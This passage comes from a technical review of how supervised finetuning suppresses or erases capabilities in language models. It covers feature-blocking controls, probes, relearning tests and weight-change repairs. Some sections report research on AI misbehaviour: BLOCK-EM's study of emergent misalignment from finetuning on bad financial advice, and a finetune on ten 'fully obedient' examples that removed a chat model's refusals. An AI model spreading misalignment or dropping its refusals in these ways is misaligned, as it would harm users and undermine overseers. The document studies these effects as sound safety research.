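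After training, the investigator should run a frozen base-model dictionary on the base and finetuned models and check that the protected features are equally strong in both on the same text. This is especially important for base-only features. If they weakened despite the block, the experiment did not prevent suppression, so intact reasoning would not show that suppression is unnecessary.

### Controlling for the size of the block

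There are far more shared features than base-only ones, so blocking all the shared features is a much larger intervention. In Minder, Dumas and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 62,373 features were shared and 5 were base-only.

Blocking that many features by projection would stop all learning in the chosen layer and every layer before it. The residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 dimensions, and the dictionaries that the Qwen Team released for it have about 32,000 features per layer. Any 2,048 linearly independent vectors span the whole space, so projecting them out leaves a gradient of zero. Reasoning would probably fail to develop regardless of what those features represented. Blocking even 1,024 random directions would remove half of the gradient's squared length on average. The workshop paper may have blocked a small selection of shared features or used a milder method, which would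 make its result more informative.

Blocking base-only features can have the opposite problem. If most of these features are inactive on reasoning text and therefore get no gradient, as in Masip and colleagues' simplified model, blocking them hardly changes training, and the language model will learn to reason as usual. Both of the paper's results could be explained by how much gradient was blocked.

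The investigator can measure this amount as the share of the gradient's squared length that the block removes:

$$s = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - g' \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

In the example above, the block removes $(3, 0)$ from $(3, 4)$, so the share is $9/25$, or 36%.

The right control is to protect a random set of features that has the same size and removes the same share of the gradient. Suppose that protecting 50 shared reasoning features removes 30% of the gradient and stops the model from learning to reason. The investigator then draws several random sets of 50 other features that also remove about 30%. If the model learns to reason with each of these sets protected, the original failure depends on which features were protected. If it fails with the random sets too, the block is too large. Matching only the number of features is not enough, because selection by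 Fisher information favours features with large gradients.

This control only works for small sets, because no comparable random set exists if the protected features make up most of the dictionary. The blocked model should also be able to learn something unrelated to reasoning, such as a list of invented facts. If it can't, it has lost the ability to learn in general.

The control for base-only features works in the same way, but the concern is that the block is too weak. If it removes only 0.1% of the gradient, the model will almost certainly still learn to reason. Learning to reason despite the block would be more informative if the base-only features carried a substantial share of the gradient. The model might fail to learn if *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* is right that some base-only features inhibit "wait", because training might then have to suppress those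 features before the model could reflect on its own steps. A well-controlled block would test whether this suppression is necessary.

### What would link suppression to the general loss

If the model still learns to reason with its base-only features protected and the controls in place, then suppressing those features is unnecessary for reasoning. But suppression may not be the cause of the general loss. The damage could come from shared features that now fire in the wrong contexts, while the loss of base-only features is a harmless side effect. In that case, protecting the base-only features would leave the model able to reason well but as brittle as before. This outcome is plausible because shared features are the most vulnerable in Masip and colleagues' analysis.

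To show that suppression causes the loss, general performance must recover when base-only features are protected. If $G$ is the score on an ability outside the training data, the fraction recovered is

$$\frac{G_{\text{protected}} - G_{\text{SFT}}}{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{SFT}}}$$

Shi and colleagues' 7B model, for example, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% on CommonsenseQA after SFT. If protecting base-only features during training raised the final score to 60%, it would recover 63% of the loss. If protecting matched random features instead raised the score to 50%, it would recover 42% of the loss, and only the difference of 21 percentage points could be attributed to protecting the base-only features in particular.

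The compared runs should have similar reasoning scores, because any block that slows training is likely to reduce forgetting, as a lower learning rate does. Investigators can compare checkpoints with equal reasoning scores or add an ordinary SFT run at a lower learning rate.

The table lists the possible outcomes for a complete experiment. Every row except the last applies only if the protected features stayed fixed and the matched random sets gave the same result as ordinary SFT.

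| Protected features | Reasoning | Other abilities | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Improves | Decline | Ordinary SFT, for comparison |
| Shared | No gain | Decline | Reasoning requires changes to shared features, but other changes cause the loss |
| Shared | No gain | Preserved | Reasoning requires changes to shared features, and the loss may come from them or from learning to reason |
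| Shared | Improves | Decline | Changes to shared features are unnecessary for reasoning and do not explain the loss |
| Shared | Improves | Preserved | Changes to shared features cause the loss but are unnecessary for reasoning |
| Base-only | Improves | Decline | Suppression is unnecessary for reasoning and does not explain the loss |
| Base-only | Improves | Preserved | Suppression causes the loss but is unnecessary for reasoning |
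| Base-only | No gain | Decline | Reasoning requires suppression, but other changes cause the loss |
| Base-only | No gain | Preserved | Reasoning requires suppression, and the loss may come from it or from learning to reason |
| Finetuned-only | No gain | Either | Reasoning requires directions that the crosscoder labelled as new |
| Finetuned-only | Improves | Either | Those directions are unnecessary for reasoning |
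| Matched random set | Same as with the chosen features | Same as with the chosen features | The size of the block explains the result |

The workshop paper's abstract reports that reasoning did not improve when shared features were protected and remained intact when base-only features were protected. It gives no general scores for either run, so two rows remain possible in each case. The most important missing result is whether other abilities declined when the base-only features were protected. Without it, a developer can't tell whether protecting those features would make a model less brittle.

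The missing scores also matter for the claim that the two mechanisms are separable. Blocking one set of features stopped reasoning and blocking the other did not, but this could be because the blocks differed in size. The claim would be much better supported if protecting base-only features also prevented the general loss while protecting a matched set of shared features did not, because a difference in size could not easily explain opposite effects on two abilities.

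Blocking the finetuned-only rows during training would test the paper's claim that SFT does not create new abilities. If the model still learns to reason without these directions, that would support the claim. If it doesn't, the directions may be new, or the crosscoder may have split reused features in two.

Ning and colleagues come closer to the missing result with their penalty on feature drift, but it does not isolate base-only features.

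### Concept ablation and language switching

Other methods constrain features during finetuning, usually to prevent an unwanted behaviour. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation finetuning at another NeurIPS 2025 workshop. The developer chooses directions that represent unwanted concepts and removes them from the activations throughout training, to push the model towards a solution that doesn't rely on those concepts. The finished model runs without the ablation.

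Concept ablation changes both the activation and the gradient, while gradient blocking changes only the gradient. If the activation is $(5, 2)$ and the unwanted direction is $(1, 0)$, ablation passes $(0, 2)$ to later layers. It also turns a gradient of $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$ on the backward pass, because the ablated coordinate no longer affects the output. Gradient blocking would produce the same gradient but leave the activation at $(5, 2)$, so later layers could still learn to use the feature. Running both methods on the same shared features could therefore test whether the model needs to change those features or only read them. If reasoning develops under gradient blocking but not under concept ablation, the model probably only needs to read them. Removing a shared feature can also damage the model directly, so this comparison needs random controls too.

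Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, used SAE features to stop models from switching languages unexpectedly, for example by inserting Chinese characters into an answer in Thai. They found features that fire much more strongly on one language than on others. The Chinese feature grew stronger in the tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese. Subtracting it just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an English feature had little effect.

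They then added a penalty to the SFT loss. For a language $L$ that the model should avoid, the penalty on a token in another language $j$ is

$$\sum_{s \in S_L} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(p_s - \alpha_j\right)$$

where $S_L$ is the set of features for language $L$, $p_s$ is the strength of feature $s$ before the SAE's own ReLU, and $\alpha_j$ is a threshold set to an average estimated in advance. The penalty is zero until a feature exceeds its threshold. The average can be negative, in which case a threshold of zero would let the feature rise well above its normal level. In one experiment with Gemma 2 2B, a threshold of zero increased unwanted switching to Russian from 0.57% of responses to 0.90%, while the estimated threshold reduced it to 0.22%.

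Deng and colleagues tested five base models, three languages and two training sets. Compared with ordinary SFT, their method cut unwanted switching by more than half in 23 of the 30 cases, although switching was already rare in most of them. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 0.81% to 0.22% for Chinese and from 0.36% to 0.00% for Korean. The method also beat a penalty that directly lowered the probability of tokens in the unwanted language, which suggests that constraining the features works somewhat better than constraining the output. Penalising features in several layers worked better than penalising them in one.

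Scores on general benchmarks were mostly close to those of ordinary SFT, but some differed. On a multilingual version of MMLU, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.1 points higher and Qwen3-8B scored 2.1 points lower. Because the comparison is with ordinary SFT and not with the base model, it doesn't show how much either method made the models forget. It does suggest that training can constrain a few well-chosen features with little harm to other abilities. *Qwen-Scope* also describes the method, but it repeats the Qwen3 figures, so it is not an independent replication.

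### Blocking a side effect of finetuning

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) is a closer parallel to the missing experiment, since it measured both the target skill and the side effect. It studied emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, was finetuned on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, it gave misaligned answers to 40% of test prompts on other subjects, up from 0%. The goal was to prevent this spread while still teaching the model to give bad financial advice.

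To choose the features, the researchers compared the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and took the 250 features that had strengthened most and the 250 that had weakened most. They steered both models with each feature to find those that could make the original model misaligned and the misaligned model behave better. From these, they kept the 20 with the largest effects, excluding any feature that made more than 10% of answers incoherent.

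They then repeated the finetuning with a penalty on changes to these features. Let $z_k$ be the strength of feature $k$ in the model during training and $z_k^B$ its strength in the frozen original model on the same token. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k - z_k^B)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k^B - z_k)^2\right]$$

where $K^+$ contains the chosen features that had strengthened in the misaligned model and $K^-$ those that had weakened. If a feature in $K^+$ has an original strength of 1.0, rising to 1.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty and falling to 0.5 adds nothing. Unlike gradient projection, this method compares the feature's actual strength with its original value, so it also counteracts indirect changes.

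At a moderate setting, the penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 21% without noticeably affecting the financial task or the coherence of the answers. At a much stronger setting, the rate fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Even if all of those incoherent answers would otherwise have been misaligned, they would account for less than a third of the drop. Freezing the layers after the penalised one reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence. The penalty on the same 20 features also worked when the training data contained other kinds of bad advice or insecure code.

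Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their features with two other sets of 20. Penalising random features did not reduce misalignment, but this penalty may have barely constrained training because most features in the dictionary of about 131,000 rarely fire. Penalising the 20 features whose strengths had changed most is a stronger control, and it reduced misalignment only partly. Investigators therefore should not choose features only by how much they changed. The base-only label in a crosscoder has the same weakness, since it describes a difference between two models without showing what that difference does.

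The $K^-$ part of the penalty could be adapted to protect base-only features from suppression. Ustaomeroglu and Qu apply the penalty only to the training answers, so the investigator would have to compute it on general text as well. Otherwise, a feature that fires on poetry but never on mathematics would have an original strength of zero throughout a mathematics dataset, and the penalty would not protect it. The penalty may also need to use strengths before the ReLU, because once a feature has fallen to zero, its strength after the ReLU has no gradient and the penalty can't bring it back. *SAE-FD* (2026), which proposes a method for training language models on a sequence of tasks, points out that strengths before the ReLU still carry a gradient.

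Ustaomeroglu and Qu got their main results after one epoch. When they trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, so its dictionary had probably not become outdated. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then searched the resulting model for features again and found new ones in the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalising both the old and the new features kept misalignment consistently lower.

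The same could happen in experiments on reasoning. A model with blocked shared features might fail to reason after one epoch but learn to do so later through other features. Similarly, protecting base-only features might preserve them while the model loses the associated abilities in some other way. General scores can also dip and recover without any block, as in Ren and colleagues' longer runs. The investigator should therefore measure both reasoning and general performance at several points during training, because a result from one epoch is not good evidence of what the model can eventually learn.

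## Telling hidden capabilities from erased ones

Blocking experiments can show which feature changes caused a loss, but not whether the lost ability still exists in the model. A small correction may restore an ability that training only hid, but the model has to relearn one that training erased. Benchmark scores can't distinguish these cases. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) examined language models after unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge. Scores fell sharply in many runs. Retraining fully restored some models, but the scores of others stayed low, often when the unlearning had used aggressive settings.

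### Probes and prompts

*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) defines two kinds of forgetting using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's frozen activations to predict the answers to an old task. Shallow forgetting is the drop in the model's own accuracy on that task, and deep forgetting is the drop in the accuracy of a newly trained probe. If the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 30% while the probe's falls from 92% to 88%, shallow forgetting is 60 points and deep forgetting is 4. In the paper's tests, image classifiers that started from a pretrained network showed almost no deep forgetting, even when training included very few old examples.

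A good probe score can mislead because the probe learns from labelled examples and may work out the answer by combining information in a way the model never did. A fair baseline is a probe on a model that never had the ability. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to write simple stories, some with plot twists, and then finetuned them to stop writing twists. They compared probes on these models with probes on a model whose training data contained no twists. Finetuning at a low learning rate removed hardly any of the information about twists, and a higher rate removed somewhat more. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends a similar baseline for unlearning, using models retrained without the data in question.

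A failed probe is also weak evidence of erasure. The information may be in another layer, or in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

Another test is whether the model can still use the old knowledge to understand a prompt. A model that no longer writes French might still read a French paragraph and continue it sensibly in English. This test uses only the model's own layers, so the result can't come from a newly trained classifier. But it measures comprehension, not production, and a model might pass by relying on names or shared vocabulary. An investigator can check for this by swapping in an unrelated paragraph in the same language. If the model's predictions get no worse, it was not using the original paragraph's meaning.

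A different prompt may bring back an ability that finetuning seemed to erase. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, credit Kotha and colleagues (2024) with showing that this can happen in language models. If a new prompt works, that is good evidence that the ability survived, unless the prompt supplies part of the answer. Failing to find such a prompt is only weak evidence that the ability is gone, because nobody can try every prompt.

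### Retraining on old examples

If an ability returns after very little retraining, the model may never have lost it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with facts about invented people in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They retrained a copy of each checkpoint for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the final checkpoint.

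This is strong evidence because one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. The retraining could not have taught the model the answers to the test questions, so it must have restored access to facts the model still stored. Zheng and colleagues call this recoverable loss spurious forgetting.

Their experiment on safety is less conclusive. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, Llama 2 7B Chat went from refusing every harmful request in a test set to refusing none. Training on ten refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. But the test included only harmful requests, so a model that had just learned to refuse everything would also do well. Adding harmless requests would show whether that had happened.

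Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, show how easily retraining can give a false positive. They used two-layer networks that recognise logical clauses, each a set of variables that must all be true. These networks are simple enough that one can see in the weights whether a clause is still there. They removed one clause by three methods and then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs.

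| Removal method | Original clause still in the weights | Median epochs to recover from examples of the clause | Recovered from examples of other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in reverse on the clause | Almost unchanged | 7 | 46% of runs |
| Subtracting the weight change that strengthens the clause | Almost unchanged | 10 | 83% of runs |
| Training a new network on the other clauses | No | 17 | 0% of runs |

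The new network had no trace of the clause, yet it passed the recovery test after 17 epochs. The test counted only how often the network recognised true examples, and the retraining data contained nothing else, so the network may have learned to answer yes to every input. When the retraining data covered all the clauses, the new network never passed. Retraining on examples of other clauses gave the most informative result, because those examples could not teach the missing clause directly. In the networks that recovered after this retraining, the weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during removal.

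### Relearning speed

Retraining can eventually restore an erased ability too, so the useful measure is how much faster the model learns it than a model that never had it. Jain and colleagues retrained their story models to write twists again. One finetuned model and the control, whose original training data had no twists, both started by writing twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the finetuned model had reached 56% and the control 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests only 16 stories per measurement and a standard error of about 12 points. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, but all six finetuned models were ahead of the control after 30 steps.

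The choice of control matters because related knowledge also speeds up learning. A model trained only on English will learn French faster than a model with random weights. To show that a finetuned model retained some French, an investigator has to compare it with the English-only model.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that a capability was erased. Finetuning may have made the old behaviour so unlikely that restoring it takes many training steps, even if the underlying information is intact.

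Jain and colleagues also restored an ability without retraining. They took a small transformer that could count one letter in a string and finetuned it to count another letter instead. After finetuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons recovered much of the original ability. They describe such neurons as a wrapper, a small addition that redirects an ability without removing it.

### Deleting half the rules of a grammar

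Luo and colleagues followed both kinds of loss over very long finetuning runs. In their artificial grammar, a root symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on through four levels, producing a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rules, each giving a different pair of symbols. The team trained transformers with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar, then finetuned them on sequences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. The finetuning data contained no new rules, so the models only had to stop using the other three.

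They measured the share of deleted rules in the model's output, which started at 50%. To test the representations, they replaced a kept rule in an input with a deleted rule for the same symbol and compared the model's activations before and after the swap. A similarity near 1 means the model still treats the two rules as synonyms. They also measured how well the model predicted a permitted token after a context full of deleted rules.

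The models soon wrote almost no deleted rules, starting with the rules that produce the tokens (level 1) and ending with those at the root (level 4). The similarity stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. It then fell at about the same time for all three levels tested, and predictions from contexts with deleted rules also got worse.

Prompting would have missed the knowledge that survived finetuning. Luo and colleagues gave the finetuned models the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and let them complete it. The models almost always used kept rules within the second half. But the second half usually fitted the first, so the models could still interpret the deleted rules even though they rarely wrote with them.

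Relearning speed was only a partly reliable sign that a capability was hidden rather than erased. Between the two losses, the models relearned the deleted rules at levels 2 to 4 much faster than a new model learned them. But they relearned the level 1 rules more slowly than a new model at every checkpoint, even while the representation of those rules was intact. A new model learns these simple rules in very few steps, whereas the finetuned model first has to undo the suppression. The relearning test used only one random seed.

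### Why behaviour changes before representations

Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $\ell$ the level of a rule and $m_{\text{keep}}$ the number of rules kept for each symbol. The number of steps until the model stops writing deleted rules, and the number until it loses their representations, scale as

$$t_{\text{suppression}} \propto \frac{m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erasure}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

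With three kept rules, the factor $3^{\ell/2}$ is about 1.7, 3, 5.2 and 9 for levels 1 to 4, so suppression takes about 5.2 times as long at the root as at the bottom. Halving the learning rate doubles the time to suppression and quadruples the time to erasure. If suppression and erasure took 1,000 and 100,000 steps at the original rate, they would take 2,000 and 400,000 at half the rate. A lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which the ability is hidden but recoverable.

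Suppression is fast because the finetuning data gives a strong and consistent signal about the outputs. At level 1, a token originally had about six possible successors, each with probability about $1/6$. After the deletion, three of them have probability $1/3$ and the others have probability zero. The initial gradient is proportional to this change in probability. At higher levels, more random choices separate the context from the next token, so deleting rules changes each prediction less and the signal is weaker.

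This argument fully supports the formula only at level 1. It treats the model's features as fixed, but a simplified model that Luo and colleagues trained with fixed features suppressed the higher-level rules more slowly than the real transformer did. The formula is also an approximation for cases where few rules remain. With three of six rules kept, their more exact expression for the signal gives a ratio of about 3.8 between the root and the bottom, instead of 5.2. The observed times fit the simpler formula, for reasons that are still unknown.

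Erasure is slow because it comes from noise. Each batch of training data pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and Adam takes steps of roughly the learning rate $\eta$ however small the gradient is. Steps in random directions mostly cancel, so after $t$ steps the weights have moved only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$, compared with about $\eta t$ if every step pointed the same way. Reaching a distance $D$ therefore takes about $(D/\eta)^2$ steps instead of $D/\eta$, so the number of steps to erasure scales as the inverse square of the learning rate.

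Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the decay of representations and the later movement of the weights both followed the inverse-square rule at three learning rates. In the second, Luo and colleagues changed the loss function so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules levelled off at a low rate, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

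### Weight decay and a pull toward the old weights

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\lambda$ is its strength. When this time was shorter than the time noise needed to erase the representations, the models lost them earlier. A pull of the same form toward the pretrained weights preserved the representations for longer or, when strong enough, for the whole run. Neither pull changed how quickly the models stopped using deleted rules, because stopping required only a small change in the weights. Staying close to the base model can therefore preserve an ability internally even if the model stops using it.

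In short runs, weight decay is unlikely to explain why SFT might suppress features that are inactive on the training data. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a typical weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1, the decay time is a million steps, so 5,000 steps would shrink the weights by only 0.5%.

Weight decay can also protect old representations indirectly. Lanzillotta and colleagues show this in a theory of image classifiers. In their theory, weight decay shrinks what remains of an old class, but it also limits how much the new classes' representations grow, and that growth would make the old classes harder to tell apart.

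### A bilingual model

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on passages whose sentences switched randomly between English and French, then finetuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French long before step 100. After about 100 steps, its activations for a French sentence started to resemble those for the same words shuffled, a sign that it was losing the sentence's meaning.

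The relearning test used a suitable control, a model that had only ever seen English. After 100 steps of finetuning on English, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as the control. Finetuning on French alone gave similar results, as did an English–Turkish pair, although there was only one finetuning run per language. With Qwen2.5-Coder models finetuned to use a single style of code formatting, the separation between hidden and erased capabilities appeared only in some cases.

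In the bilingual model, real erasure came after about 1,000 steps. A lower learning rate may explain why the model in Zheng and colleagues' study kept 96% of its facts through 62,500 steps of finetuning. Their rate was 12 times lower, so if the inverse-square rule applies to both models, erasure would take 144 times as many steps, or about 144,000. This comparison is rough because the models and data differ in many other ways, but it suggests that we can't tell whether SFT has hidden or erased a capability without knowing the learning rate and the number of steps.

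### Recall that recovers without old data

Palit and colleagues found that finetuning can first hide old facts and then reveal them again. They trained a transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, they gave each group a different half of the possible answers. They then finetuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half, with no further training on A or B.

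With standard transformer blocks, accuracy on group A fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% and then slowly declined to 75%. With attention layers only, it fell as low as 12%, but even then the correct answer ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86% of A's facts. The model had started to rank answers from the other half higher, rather than confusing A's facts with one another.

The explanation treats the model as a memory that looks up answers by key. The key for a fact represents the person and the attribute in question. Because "The hometown of X is" has the same form for everyone, any two keys have a shared part, whose size is $\alpha$, and the rest is specific to each fact. A weight matrix turns the key $k_a$ of an old fact into a hidden state $h_a$, from which the model reads the answer. When the model trains on $n$ new facts, $h_a$ changes at the rate

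$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\,(k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the loss for new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state, and $\bar\delta$ is the average of these gradients. The overlap $k_b^\top k_a$ is close to $\alpha$ for every pair of facts. The right-hand side is therefore the same for every old fact, and all the hidden states move together.

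This shared movement is fast. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 new facts, it has a weight of 0.5, which is 64 times the $1/128$ weight of the correction specific to one new fact. The new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary, so every gradient pushes toward that half. If the answers were spread over the whole vocabulary, the gradients would mostly cancel in the average.

The shift leaves the differences between old facts intact, but normalization makes them harder to detect. Suppose the hidden states for two facts are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and finetuning adds $(3, 3)$ to both. They become $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$, which still differ by 1 in each coordinate. Transformers rescale hidden states to a standard length before each layer processes them. Rescaled to length 1, they become $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which differ by only 0.2 in each coordinate.

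Normalization also causes the shift to reverse. Early in finetuning, the parts of the hidden states specific to the new facts point to wrong answers. A larger shift makes normalization shrink these parts, which lowers the loss, so the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, these parts point to the right answers and shrinking them raises the loss, so training reduces the shift. Old and new facts share the shift, so reducing it makes the old facts readable again. Without normalization, the shift wouldn't reverse, because a large shift wouldn't shrink the specific parts.

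The full pattern needs three conditions:

- The keys must share a part. With less in common, the collapse weakens into gradual forgetting.
- The new answers must be concentrated in one region of the vocabulary. If they are spread out, the old facts only decline gradually.
- The network must normalize its hidden states. Otherwise, the old facts collapse and never recover.

The slow decline afterwards occurs because keys also overlap slightly in their specific parts, so each new fact disturbs individual old facts in its own way. These small changes accumulate, and nothing reverses them. Palit and colleagues separated the two effects in the transformer by subtracting the average change in the output scores of A's facts. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline, which corresponds to erasure.

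### One direction in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues then finetuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on new facts and tracked 422 real facts, of which it initially recalled 87%. The new facts concerned either invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or real products and their manufacturers. At several checkpoints, they took the change in each weight matrix since the start of finetuning and removed its largest component, a matrix with one input direction and one output direction. This component made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

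| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, component removed | New facts recalled | New facts, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Most of the old facts were therefore still in the model. When the new facts were about invented people, further training alone also partly restored recall of the old ones, but it never did when the new facts were about real products. Palit and colleagues think this is because the type of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful for the new facts and training never removes it. The two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the experiment covers only one model.

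Removing a random component of the same size changed nothing, but this is a fairly weak control because a random direction hardly overlaps with the directions the model uses. Removing the second-largest component would be a stricter test. The edit also lowers recall of the new product facts, which makes it more useful as a diagnostic than as a practical repair. Still, it does more than reverse some of the training. When the edited model recalled 66% of the product facts, it recalled 79% of the old ones, while the unedited model recalled 72% of the old ones at the point in training where its recall of product facts was the same.

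### What a missing base-only feature shows

These experiments tracked facts and rules rather than crosscoder features, but a shared shift could easily make a feature look base-only. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1.0 on some prompts and 0 on others, and the dictionary sets any strength below 0.5 to zero. If finetuning shifts all the activations in a way that lowers the feature's strength by 0.7 on every prompt, the values before thresholding become 0.3 and −0.7, so the feature never fires. Yet the two kinds of prompt are still 1.0 apart, and a linear probe could separate them perfectly.

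To check whether a feature only seems erased because finetuning shifted the activations overall, an investigator can subtract the average change in activations before applying the dictionary. The average should cover prompts both with and without the feature. If it covers only prompts where the feature used to fire, subtracting it could make a feature that was really erased seem to return.

Luo and colleagues' finetuned models could still interpret deleted rules that they no longer wrote, so the features for those rules would rarely fire on the models' own outputs. Researchers should therefore also run both models on the base model's answers.

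Telling hidden capabilities from erased ones requires more than one checkpoint, because a feature that is missing during a collapse may return later. Running a frozen base-model dictionary on every checkpoint would show whether the base-only features disappear early and together, as expected from a shared shift, or gradually and one at a time.

To claim erasure, an investigator would also need to show that probes and relearning do no better on the finetuned model than on one that never had the feature or ability. For a large pretrained model, no such comparison model exists, and training one would be very expensive. A cheaper option is to teach the base model a set of invented facts before SFT and hold back a similar set. If, after SFT, the model relearns the taught facts no faster than it learns the held-back ones, the taught facts have probably been erased. This test would measure how much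 that SFT run erases in general, though recently taught facts may be more fragile than knowledge from pretraining.

### From facts and rules to general reasoning

Facts are convenient for these tests because a model can't guess them, but general abilities are harder to test. Retraining on half of a common-sense benchmark might restore the score by teaching the answer format or common sense itself, even if the old ability had been erased. Retraining on multiple-choice questions about an unrelated subject would be more informative, because it could restore the format but teach little common sense.

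An ability that takes many steps can also fall somewhere between hidden and erased. If a solution takes ten steps and finetuning lowers the reliability of each from 100% to 95%, the model will get only about 60% of solutions right, assuming independent errors. Slight erosion of many features could therefore look like the loss of a whole ability. A probe can test whether the features needed for reasoning are present, but not whether the model still combines them.

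The grammar also differs from reasoning data in that deleting rules adds nothing new to learn. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level with new ones. The models first lost much of their ability to predict the affected structure, then slowly learned the new version. The experiment did not establish whether the models had completely lost the old rules.

SFT on worked solutions seems to meet the three conditions for a shared shift. Transformers normalize their activations, the prompts have a common format, and the solutions tend to use similar openings and vocabulary. Much of the early loss could therefore be reversible. But worked solutions also share a structure that helps predict them, as product types helped predict manufacturers, so further training may not undo the shift. In Ren and colleagues' runs, many general scores dipped and recovered, which resembles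 the pattern in group A, but answer length changed at the same time. One could test whether a shared shift was responsible by removing the largest component of each weight change at the bottom of such a dip and rerunning the general benchmarks.

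## Restoring or protecting lost capabilities

Repairing a finetuned model can also test whether finetuning erased an ability or just hid it, but only if the recovered ability comes from the finetuned weights. Some repairs restore base-model weights, let the base model write the answer, or train on examples of the lost skill. These repairs could raise the model's score even if the finetuned weights retained nothing of the ability.

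### Filtering the weight change

Abro and Tahir need only a model's weights before and after finetuning. They assume that the change in each weight matrix is a mixture of a few strong components, which carry the new skill, and random noise left over from training. The repair has four steps:

1. Subtract the base weights from the finetuned weights to get the change $\Delta$.
2. Split $\Delta$ into components, each with one input direction $v_i$, one output direction $u_i$ and a size $s_i$, so that $\Delta = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top$.
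3. Discard every component smaller than a threshold $\tau$. For a square matrix, $\tau$ is about 2.86 times the median size.
4. Add the remaining components back to the base weights.

The threshold comes from random matrix theory. In a large square matrix of pure noise, the largest component is about 2.5 times the median, so a component above 2.86 times the median is unlikely to be noise. In one Llama matrix, 30 of 3,072 components exceeded this threshold. The repair uses no data and takes at most three minutes on one A100 GPU for the models tested.

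The largest recovery was in Qwen3.5-4B finetuned on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Its GSM8K score had fallen from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the filter raised it to 81.6% without lowering the MedQA score. Across all 30 damaged scores, the filter recovered 81% of the loss on average. It also kept 73% of the gains from finetuning on other benchmarks. An older method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the original and finetuned models. It recovered 76% of the loss and kept 56% of those gains, although it gave the better overall balance in four of the seven Llama runs.

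Abro and Tahir also report that repaired models retain 97.3% of the finetuned models' scores on the target task. This figure makes the repair look more successful than it is because it compares scores rather than gains over the base models. The base models would get about 78% by the same measure.

### What the filter shows about the damage

If a model recovers a capability when part of the weight change from finetuning is discarded, that doesn't show that the discarded part caused the damage. Abro and Tahir compared several ways of shrinking the weight change in Qwen3.5-4B finetuned on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. "Size kept" is the overall magnitude of the remaining change, relative to the original change.

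| Weight change | Size kept | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 93.0 | 50.6 | 63.9 |
| All (finetuned model) | 1 | 57.1 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| Largest components only | 0.50 | 90.3 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| Everything halved | 0.50 | 91.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
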